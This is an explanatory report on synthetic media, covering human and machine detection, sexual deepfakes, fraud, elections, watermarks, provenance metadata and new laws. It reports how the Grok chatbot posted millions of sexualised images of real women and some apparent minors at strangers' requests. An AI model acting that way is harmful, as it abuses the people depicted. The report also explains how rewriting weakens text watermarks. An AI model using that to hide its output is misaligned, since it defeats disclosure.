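Nearly all these participants knew that they were looking for fakes. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023) tested something closer to ordinary viewing. Some people watched five genuine videos, others watched four genuine videos and a deepfake, and both groups were then asked whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary. About a third of each group said yes, so the deepfake raised no extra suspicion. The comparison group was essential because some people suspect even genuine videos. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), some viewers of an unaltered video said it had been digitally altered.

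People also spend less time on a clip in a feed than in a test. Participants in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* needed more than ten seconds on average to do meaningfully better than chance, far longer than most people look at a picture while scrolling. Small screens may make fakes harder for older viewers to spot. In Kim and Kim's test, accuracy fell by 0.61 percentage points per year of age on phones and 0.23 on computers, though people chose their own device, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

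In some ways, fakes are easier to spot in everyday life than in these tests. Most of the tests removed sound, captions and any sign of who had posted the clip, all of which can expose a fake. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners judged longer and unscripted speech more accurately, and suggest asking a suspicious caller open questions to keep them talking. Other people can also help. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studied a Reddit forum where users examine doubtful images and videos together.

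Fakes made up half of the items in most of these tests, but they may be much rarer in a person's feed. If so, most suspicions would be false alarms, as with filters that look for rare harmful requests. If 1 clip in 100 were fake and people judged clips as participants did in Xue and colleagues' study, fewer than 2% of the clips they called fake would be fake.

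## What synthetic media has been used for: sexual imagery, fraud and politics

The evidence of harm from synthetic media is strongest for sexual imagery, because making or sharing the picture itself harms the person shown. In fraud and politics, the harm depends on what people do after they see or hear a fake, which is much harder to trace.

### Sexual images of children

In September 2023, parents in the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that local boys had used an app to turn ordinary photographs of more than 20 girls into nudes and had shared them. This is nonconsensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a real person, genuine or generated, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Cases like this become public when a victim or parent finds the pictures and complains.

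The IWF counts material that its analysts find or that members of the public report. In 2025 it assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 in 2024. 65% of the 2025 videos fell into the most severe category in UK law. Girls made up 97% of the children in the illegal AI-generated images.

The total number of items rose by 14% in 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), while the number of videos rose by more than 26,000%. The charity's two-year total of 15,036 implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images, so the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025. That fits what analysts told the charity, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, which is that offenders seem to have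 moved to video as open video models became available. Measured by the number of reports containing such material rather than by items, growth was 154%, from 193 to 491.

AI-generated material still accounts for a small share of confirmed reports of child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* gives a total of 311,610 such reports, and the 491 involving AI-generated material are about 0.16% of them.

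These counts miss anything that offenders make and keep on their own computers. They also miss synthetic images that analysts mistake for photographs, some of which may be in the figures for ordinary photographs instead. IWF analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they already know the victim it depicts, and Desmarais (2026) reports for Euronews that investigators find it increasingly difficult to tell synthetic images from photographs. The IWF counts files, and one offender can make hundreds of files of the same girl, so its total doesn't show how many children were harmed.

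### The Grok episode

On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, the social network X introduced a feature for altering photographs of real people with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. A user could reply to a stranger's post and ask Grok to "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the result publicly.

For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Nearly all were replies, and 97.5% of the replies came from someone other than the author of the original post. The replies included questions as well as image requests. In the abuse Bouchaud describes, teenagers posted pictures of themselves with harmless requests, such as to appear as a ballerina. Other users then told Grok to put them in bikinis or sexual poses, and Grok produced the images.

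Use of Grok's image generator increased sharply after 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, and about a week later it said that Grok's account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Its separate app and website still let users make sexual images in private.

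Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in one sample were still accessible on 15 January. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit deepfakes still on the Grok platform. Several countries temporarily banned Grok, and an EU investigation of X was unresolved in December. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

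### How researchers estimated its scale

Each estimate depends on a sample and a definition, because nobody examined every picture. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to detect women and the other to classify pictures as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a 24-hour count by Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher.

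| Estimate | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | About 20,000, 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000, 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65%, or 3 million in 11 days |
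| Oh | One day in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | About 6,700 an hour |

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the count behind CCDH's larger figure, 12,995 sexualised images in the sample. With so many, chance matters very little. It matters more for the images of children, of which CCDH found 101. Scaling up gives

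(101 / 20,000) × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

and sampling error alone puts the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the centre judged every age correctly. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. CCDH's figure is a central estimate, though, not a minimum, and covers sexualised images that appeared to depict children. Some of them, such as a child in a swimsuit, may not meet the legal definition. Bouchaud found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing by checking by hand the pictures in which a model had detected minors. That is 0.15% of the sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%, but most of Bouchaud's images predate the surge.

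The figure of three million is not a count of victims either. *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, notes that CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves, and many pictures may show the same woman. But the estimates leave out everything that users made privately in the app. Conger and colleagues offer a rough comparison with MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Its videos were generally far more explicit than a bikini picture, but they took years to collect, while Grok published far more images to a much larger audience within days.

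Such images on X also came from sources other than Grok. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, written for the research group AlgorithmWatch, describes posts that invited users to see a neighbour or acquaintance without clothes.

### What victims report

Surveys can reach victims whose pictures no analyst has seen. In 2023 Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries. About 2.2% said they had been victims of synthetic sexual imagery, and 1.8% admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share it. Careless answers could noticeably inflate rates this low. If 1 respondent in 100 wrongly ticked "yes", the true rate of victimisation would be nearer 1.2%. But the survey also misses victims who don't know that the pictures exist, which makes its figure too low.

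The rates for young people seem to be higher. Thorn, an American child-protection nonprofit, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for a 2025 report. About 6% said they had been targets of deepfake nudes, and about 13% said they knew someone who had been. The second figure is quoted more often, but it measures prevalence poorly because a whole class may know the same victim. UNICEF and its partners estimated in 2026, from surveys in 11 countries, that at least 1.2 million children had had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. The surveys and the IWF's count measure different things, but the gap between 1.2 million children and 491 reports suggests that most cases never reach a hotline.

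### Fraud: the Arup case

The best-known deepfake fraud took place in Hong Kong in early 2024. A finance employee at Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee suspected a scam until a video call with what appeared to be the officer and several colleagues, all of whom were fake. The employee then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million), and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

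Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public footage and added cloned voices, with little real interaction during the call. The fraud therefore would not have needed software that could respond in real time. The video removed the suspicion that the message had raised, but the fraud also relied on older methods, including secrecy and an instruction that seemed to come from a superior.

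### Which losses belong to synthetic media

The newest official figures for the United States come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 people filed 22,364 complaints labeled as AI-related and reported losing $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses from all internet crime.

AARP, an American organisation for older people, describes the $893 million as losses tied to AI-related scams, including cloned voices and deepfakes. The FBI uses a much looser definition, applying the label when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". A complaint about a fake fund that advertised an AI trading system would qualify even if people produced every message, picture and voice.

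Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million. Some of these schemes used generated videos of celebrities or company heads, and others used chatbots to help write messages. The FBI gives no separate figure for either. Its breakdown by type of crime is also incomplete, as the categories add up to 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, well below the overall totals.

Reported losses are much smaller in the categories closest to familiar deepfake stories. Companies reported losing $30 million to AI-related business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. That is about 1% of all losses to this crime, and only slightly more than Arup lost in one case. People reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. Even this sum is hard to attribute to voice cloning,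 because victims can rarely prove that the voice was artificial, and scammers were impersonating grandchildren by phone long before cloning was possible.

The true losses could also be higher than reported, because many people never report fraud and those who do may not have noticed a fake. The FBI points to the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud as evidence that many victims don't realise AI was involved. But the gap between $632 million and $8.6 billion could just as well consist of frauds that used no AI. The figures can't show a trend yet because the FBI did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024.

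Forecasts of total harm are even weaker. In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte projected that generative AI could help raise US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. The 2023 figure is close to the FBI's total of $12.5 billion for all internet crime that year. The $40 billion is therefore a projection of reported fraud in general, not of losses from deepfakes alone.

To estimate total losses from synthetic media fraud reliably, researchers would have to establish, for each case, whether the victim encountered synthetic media and whether the fraud would have failed without it. Investigators can sometimes establish both for a single large case such as Arup. There is enough evidence to say that synthetic media plays some part in a growing variety of frauds, but not enough to put a figure on the total losses.

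### Elections: the predictions and the 2024 record

Many experts expected AI to do much more harm in the 2024 elections than it did. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election", in which deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud would flood voters. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, partly because of AI.

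Fake audio of politicians has circulated before elections. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording spread in which a party leader, Michal Šimečka, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost. Nobody measured how many voters heard the recording and changed their minds, though some commentators concluded that it had decided the election. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in a cloned version of President Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in the state's primary, which Biden won.

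Researchers who counted AI fakes in the 2024 elections found few. Britain's Alan Turing Institute identified 16 that went viral during the UK general election and 11 across the European Parliament and French elections, and saw no sign that they had changed the results. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes collected by the magazine Wired. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, as when a candidate who had lost their voice used a generated one. They judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

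Experiments also suggest why a better fake need not persuade more people. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger presented Americans with invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren as video, audio or text. The deepfake videos fooled many people, but no more than the audio or text versions did. Political advertising of any sort has small effects. In 59 experiments, Alexander Coppock and colleagues found that a single advertisement moved voting intentions by less than one percentage point on average.

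### The 2026 US midterms

The midterms were a harder test because campaigns used AI on a much larger scale. At the start of October, Franz and Ridout (2026) reported $80 million of spending on almost 170 advertisements in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. Later that month the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 advertisements worth more than $137 million, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The figure for the previous cycle was $50,000. After the vote, Deck (2026) put the total at $187 million in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* and reported that Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the advertisements.

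These sums are what campaigns paid to promote advertisements containing AI-generated material, whether or not it was deceptive. One advertisement depicted a candidate hosting a party at which Iranian leaders attacked a Star of David with scimitars, which few viewers would take for real footage. Some viewers might take another for real footage, which showed a Republican candidate embracing Hillary Clinton. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that AI was used. The Wesleyan project considered its count "almost certainly" too low, because AI use is difficult to detect.

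Javaid (2026) concludes in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (NPR) that the ads failed to move voters. Republicans suffered heavy losses, and James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. These results are evidence against an overwhelming effect from AI ads, but they can't rule out a smaller one, since Talarico might have won by more without the ads.

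A fake could decide a very close election even if its effect were almost impossible to detect in the result. Suppose it reaches a tenth of voters and persuades 1 in 100 of them to switch sides. That would move 0.1% of all votes and change the margin by 0.2 percentage points.

AI also reached voters in less visible ways. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI disrupted. The operation tried to place almost 100 false stories by seven invented reporters in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and some legitimate outlets published them. As with the political advertisements, there is no good measure of how the stories affected readers.

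### The liar's dividend

Synthetic media can also help guilty people who never make a fake, because they can dismiss genuine evidence as fabricated. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend".

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a politician took a bribe, and then sees a video of it. Assume that such a video would certainly appear if the bribe took place, and that a fake would appear with probability f if it did not. Seeing the video multiplies the odds of guilt by 1/f. If f is 0.001, the viewer should now be about 99% sure. If f rises to 0.1 because anyone can make such a video, the same genuine recording should leave the viewer only about 53% sure. The politician benefits from this doubt without having to deny anything, even though the viewer has reasoned soundly.

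People have tried to dismiss genuine images and recordings as AI-generated. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at an airport was AI-generated. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers suggested in a lawsuit over a fatal crash that recorded statements by Musk might be deepfakes, but the judge rejected the argument. The IWF describes a "deepfake defence" in which offenders claim that genuine recordings of child abuse are synthetic and show no real child. These examples don't establish how often the tactic works.

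Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians benefit from dismissing real scandals as false or fake. Participants learned of real scandals, and some then read a denial from the politician involved. When participants read about the scandal in text, the denial won back some support, more than an apology or silence did. When they saw a video of it, the denial was largely ineffective. The denials did not lower participants' general trust in the media. The experiments predate the most convincing video generators, so denying a real video may work better now than it did then.

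Other experiments have tested whether deepfakes, and warnings about them, make people doubt what they see. In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions left more people uncertain than misled, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve genuine political videos but no better at spotting fakes.

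Voters who ask a chatbot whether an image or recording is real may get little help. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had produced it themselves. Relatively few voters may be asking, though. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

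### Exaggerated fears or lost trust

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study misinformation, argue that fears about AI and elections have been exaggerated. They say most voters already have firm loyalties and see little false content, and people who want to believe a false story don't need a convincing fake. In their view, AI makes lies easier to produce, but the supply of lies never limited their influence. The counts from 2024 and the experiments on persuasion fit this argument, and the midterms give it some further support.

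The opposing view is that researchers have been looking for the wrong harm. Experts who spoke to CNA thought the real damage might be deeper divisions and lost trust, and *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports the fear that voters will start to doubt what is real. Bode and Groome describe survey data in which election officials worried most about the accuracy of AI-generated election content and its effect on public trust, which the officials regard as their most valuable asset. They need that trust for people to believe genuine footage of a vote count, for example.

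This second view is harder to test because trust in elections and news was falling in many places before generative AI, and there is no comparison country with the same politics but no deepfakes. The survey of officials measured their fears rather than changes in voters' beliefs. The laboratory evidence is mixed. Vaccari and Chadwick found that uncertainty was associated with lower trust, but Schiff and colleagues found no general loss of trust. Trust could also decline gradually over several elections without any single fake causing it.

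The evidence against large effects on votes is therefore fairly good, but the evidence on trust is too limited to settle the question. Researchers could learn more by showing the same people genuine recordings each year and tracking the share they reject as fake. A faster rise among people who see more synthetic media would support the second view, although those people may also differ from others in their politics and habits.

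## Detecting, labelling and removing synthetic media

Since people and chatbots often fail to recognise synthetic media, engineers have tried three technical ways to identify it. Detectors look for traces of generation in the finished file. Watermarks are statistical signals that a generator places in its output so that software can recognise it later. Provenance metadata is a signed record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file. All three can provide evidence that a file is synthetic, but a file with no trace, watermark or record may still be fake. Lawmakers have begun to require marking of synthetic media and to make platforms remove sexual fakes, and some of the new laws face court challenges.

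### Detectors in the laboratory and in the wild

A detector is a classifier trained on large sets of genuine and generated files. Many generators produce a small internal version of an image and then enlarge it, which leaves regular patterns among neighbouring pixels. Some detectors learn those patterns. Others focus on very fine detail or use the general visual features that a large image model has already learned.

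The traces that detectors look for are faint, and ordinary sharing damages them because platforms compress uploads and users add subtitles, stickers and skin-smoothing filters. Detectors also go out of date, because new generators leave different traces. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, estimate that 82% of existing deepfake datasets rely on forgery methods more than three years old. They built a newer dataset, DeepFake-MIX, from social media clips, older collections and the output of 26 forgery methods. Detectors that were about 99% accurate on FaceForensics++, a standard laboratory dataset from 2019, were 68.2% accurate on real-world deepfakes. Detectors trained on FaceForensics++ were about 80% accurate on DeepFake-MIX.

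*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises results on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes shared on social media in 2024. No commercial system reached 90% accuracy. Open-source detectors lost about half their AUC, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, so a detector that had been nearly perfect would fall close to chance.

The hardest recent test for still images is Yu, Zhang and colleagues' *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026). It contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that circulated online, many of them as evidence for claims about public events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Reviewers accepted an image as AI-made only when there was specific evidence for it, such as the creator's admission or the original photograph. The researchers scored each detector by its balanced accuracy:

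balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of fakes caught + share of genuine photographs accepted)

PE-518, a detector the researchers trained themselves, averaged 95.0% accuracy on eight earlier benchmarks. On the new benchmark, it caught 22.8% of the fakes and accepted 98.3% of the genuine photographs, for an average accuracy of about 60.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

| System | Type | Fakes caught | Genuine photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
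|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | Image detector | 22.8% | 1.7% | 60.6% |
| B-Free | Image detector | 36.3% | 3.1% | 66.6% |
| FakeVLM | Language model specialised in detection | 66.5% | 49.5% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General-purpose model | 40.5% | 1.7% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | General-purpose model | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |

The ten image detectors averaged 58%. A lower threshold for calling an image fake would have caught more fakes but also caused more false alarms. The threshold doesn't explain the whole drop, because the detectors also became worse at ranking fakes above genuine photographs, which doesn't depend on any threshold.

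General-purpose models did best partly because they used clues outside the picture. The team had 126 of the fakes both as whole posts and cropped to the image alone, and cropping cut the share that GPT-5.6 Sol caught from 61.9% to 34.1%. In one case the model rejected a picture of a train because of the watermark from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but accepted the same picture without it. Yu and colleagues also warn that the models may have been exposed to some of these images before, which would make them look better at detection than they are. But the models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and they might do better with more.

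Small edits were the hardest to catch. In one example from China, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems both accepted the original and rejected the edit. On 17 of 20 such pairs, most systems accepted both versions.

A detector's result is best treated as a reason to look for other evidence, such as an earlier copy of the picture. When fakes are rare, most of the pictures it flags can be real. A pass is even weaker evidence, because the best system in this test missed 40% of the fakes.

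### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal that the generator adds deliberately, so detecting it doesn't depend on accidental traces. In the best-known method for text, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, software combines a secret key with the preceding word to select part of the vocabulary before the model picks each word. It then makes the selected words slightly more probable. The selection changes with the preceding word, so readers see no obvious pattern.

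Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the favoured words. Let T be the number of words, γ the share of the vocabulary on each favoured list, and g the number of favoured words in the text. Text written without the key should contain about γT favoured words, and the detector measures how far the count lies above that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose that half the vocabulary is favoured each time (γ = 0.5) and that 130 words out of 200 are favoured. Then

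z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

Chance alone would produce a score this high in fewer than 1 text in 50,000. Shorter texts score much lower. A 40-word text with the same 65% share of favoured words has 26 of them and scores only 1.9, which chance would produce in about 1 text in 25. Editing also lowers the score. If someone rewrites the second half of the 200-word text, the expected number of favoured words falls to 65 + 50 = 115 and the score to 2.1.

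Anthropic chose a different method for Claude, described in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). It is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, and it changes only the source of the randomness used to choose words. As a simplified example, suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. Software would normally draw a random number between 0 and 1 and write "overcast" if the number is below 0.6. With the watermark, it calculates the number from a key and the last few words. "Overcast" still comes up about 60% of the time, but a detector with the key can recalculate the numbers and check whether the words fit them.

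Both methods work only where there is a choice between words. Nearly every competent writer would put "4" after "2 + 2 =", so the "4" can't carry a signal. Code and factual passages therefore carry a weaker watermark than free prose does. If Claude corrects only a few commas in someone's essay, the signal may be too weak to detect. The watermark probably survives light editing of Claude's own prose, but a complete rewrite removes it. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, describes a tool whose developer says it can strip the watermark from Claude's text.

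A positive watermark test shows that Claude was probably involved, but it can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A negative test doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because another company's model would use a different key or no watermark. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also leave out the watermarking step.

Developers also watermark images and video, usually by making many small changes that people can't see. Fact-checkers have already used such watermarks, and Yu and colleagues relied on some of the published findings when labelling their fakes.

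### Provenance metadata

The main standard for provenance metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera makers, photo-editing programs and AI companies use it. When a camera takes a picture, it writes a record of the device and the time, along with a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. The camera then signs the record with a private cryptographic key. An editing program can add a second signed record that lists the changes and refers to the first.

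Software checks the file by recalculating the hash and testing the signature with the signer's public key. The hash no longer matches if someone has altered the picture without adding a record, and the signature fails if someone has altered the record. An AI company can use the same system to disclose that its model generated a file, as Anthropic does by attaching signed records to the image files Claude makes.

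The record is stored in the file but separately from the picture itself, so it is easy to lose. Many platforms strip metadata when they process an upload, and a screenshot creates a new file without the original's record. Software that checks for records cannot distinguish a genuine press photograph whose record a platform has removed from a fake that never had one. As a partial remedy, C2PA allows a watermark in the picture to point to a stored copy of the record, but somebody has to look it up.

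An intact provenance record doesn't prove that a photograph shows what it appears to show. A camera will correctly sign a photograph of a staged event, or of a fake displayed on a good screen. The signature can also be wrong. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer got the camera to sign an image that lacked a valid history.

| | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows | What defeats it |
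|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | The file resembles known fakes | Little, especially for small edits | New generators, compression, local edits |
| Watermark | A particular company's model was probably involved | Nothing about other models | Rewriting, heavy editing, unmarked models |
| Provenance metadata | The signer vouched for this history, and the file has not changed since | Nothing, since most files have no record | Screenshots, platforms that strip metadata |

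### The European marking duty

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI generators to make their output "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The duty covers text, images, audio and video, whether or not they concern matters of public interest, according to the law firm Revera's summary, *Anthropic Adopts EU Practices on Labeling AI-Generated Content*. Anthropic says about 190 organisations had signed a code of practice on how to comply, and that models launched before August have a transition period.

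Those who publish AI-generated text have a separate duty to disclose it. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, this duty generally applies only when the text informs the public about certain matters of public interest. It doesn't apply if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

Anthropic's watermark set off a public argument in August. Mike Masnick, who writes the technology policy blog Techdirt, objected that the EU was regulating a threat that had mostly not appeared. He expects people who dislike AI to use the watermark to accuse writers of cheating, even writers who used a model sensibly. A detector gives only a yes or no, however the model was used. Masnick also pointed out that the code doesn't require marking for text that a model has only tidied up, spellchecked or translated, and he doubted Anthropic's explanation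 that it had no lasting way to limit the watermark to Europe.

According to Anthropic, the watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, and it is barely detectable in text that Claude has only lightly corrected. But a translation by Claude carries the full watermark, because Claude chooses every word. Someone who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English could therefore appear to have used AI to write it. Detectors that rely on writing style cause a similar problem, for a different reason, when they wrongly flag people writing in a second language.

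For now, few people could use the watermark itself to make such an accusation, because only a limited set of users, including some enterprises that need to check their own output, have access to Anthropic's detector. Anthropic plans to widen access. A watermark does little to inform the public if they can't check for it, but an open detector would also let people test whether their edits had removed it.

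Masnick's claim that deepfakes are not much of a problem holds up better for elections than for sexual imagery. Text watermarks do nothing about sexual imagery, and people can make it without any mark by using open-weight image models. Marking will probably help most with content from people who aren't trying to hide where it came from.

### The Take It Down Act

American federal law focuses on the harm rather than the technology. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate imagery, including AI-generated images. According to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026), publishing a fake of an adult is a crime if the material is not a matter of public concern and the publisher intended or caused harm.

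Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image, along with known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The word "identical" leaves a gap for altered copies. Software can find exact copies by comparing hashes, but cropping a picture or changing one pixel gives it a completely different hash. Platforms can use matching that tolerates small changes, at some risk of removing the wrong picture.

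The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints when the duty took effect. It later sent warning letters to 12 companies with "nudify" tools, which turn photographs of clothed people into nudes. It told them they appeared to have no process for removal requests and that each violation could cost up to $53,088. In September, it invited victims to report platforms that missed the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). Through October, the agency appears to have relied on warnings and complaints rather than lawsuits.

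Critics of the removal duty worry about censorship, as CTV News reported when enforcement began. A platform has two days to decide whether a request is valid and risks a penalty if it wrongly leaves an image up. The Act protects it from liability if it takes down a lawful image in good faith, and the person who posted the image has no guaranteed way to contest the decision. The safest policy for a platform is therefore to remove almost anything that someone reports, which a politician could exploit to get rid of an embarrassing but lawful picture. Supporters can answer that the duty covers only a narrow class of images, and that every day of delay gives people time to save and repost a victim's picture.

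Branum (2025) raised a different concern in Tech Policy Press, that ambiguities in the Act give companies wide latitude in how they comply. Both criticisms could be right, since one platform might remove lawful pictures automatically while another makes its request form hard to use.

Prosecutors have used the criminal part of the Act against whole sites. In June 2026, US authorities seized CFake.com and SOCFake.com, which published sexual deepfakes of actresses, journalists, politicians and other well-known women. Prosecutors said it was the first seizure of web domains under the Act. TechSpot reports that Italian police had alerted the Americans and that French police arrested a man in Nice accused of helping to run CFake. French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, along with 200,000 user accounts and 4 million views a month.

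In *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, the campaign group NCOSE, which had pushed for the Act, treats the seizures as proof that the law has force. A seizure stops people from reaching a site at its usual address, but it doesn't delete copies that users have saved, and operators who remain free can move surviving files to a new address.

### Does removal work?

The best evidence comes from an experiment on X that predates the 48-hour duty. Hindi (2026), writing for the University of Michigan, reports that Li Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images, then reported half as copyright violations and half under the platform's policy on nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours and none of the others in more than three weeks.

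Both groups contained the same kind of pictures, so X was able to remove either group quickly. The difference is most likely because American copyright law exposes a platform to liability if it ignores a valid notice, while the other reports relied only on X's own rules. The Take It Down Act is meant to create the same pressure for intimate images, which is useful for victims of deepfakes because they often don't own the copyright in the picture. But the experiment involved 50 images on one platform and can't show how platforms have behaved since May 2026.

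There is much less evidence from after the deadline. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, checked reporting forms on 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline. A form shows only that a victim can ask for removal. To learn whether platforms comply, researchers would have to repeat the Michigan experiment on several platforms, measure the time to removal, and search for reposts in the following weeks. They should also report some lawful images to find out how often platforms remove those by mistake.

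### Minnesota's ban and xAI's lawsuit

While removal comes only after someone has made and shared a picture, Minnesota has banned the tools used to make it. Its law, which passed by 197 votes to 1 and took effect on 1 August 2026, forbids companies from letting users make realistic images that add an intimate body part to a picture of an identifiable person. MPR News (2026) reports that people shown in the images can sue, that a company could face a $500,000 penalty for each unlawful use, and that the law exempts work requiring technical or artistic skill.

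xAI, whose chatbot Grok had flooded X with sexualised images the previous winter, sued on 27 July. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Its main complaint is strict liability, which Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, explains as liability whether or not the company knew about or intended the result. Fortune (2026) adds that xAI considers the definition of "intimate part" too broad, because it covers parts of the body that people routinely show in public.

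Strict liability matters because no filter is perfect. Suppose users in Minnesota make a million edits a month with a service whose filter lets through one forbidden image per 100,000 edits. Ten images would get through, and the company could owe up to $5 million for that month, however careful it had been. It could reduce this risk by also refusing many lawful edits, such as edits to beach photographs or medical illustrations, which free-speech lawyers call a chilling effect.

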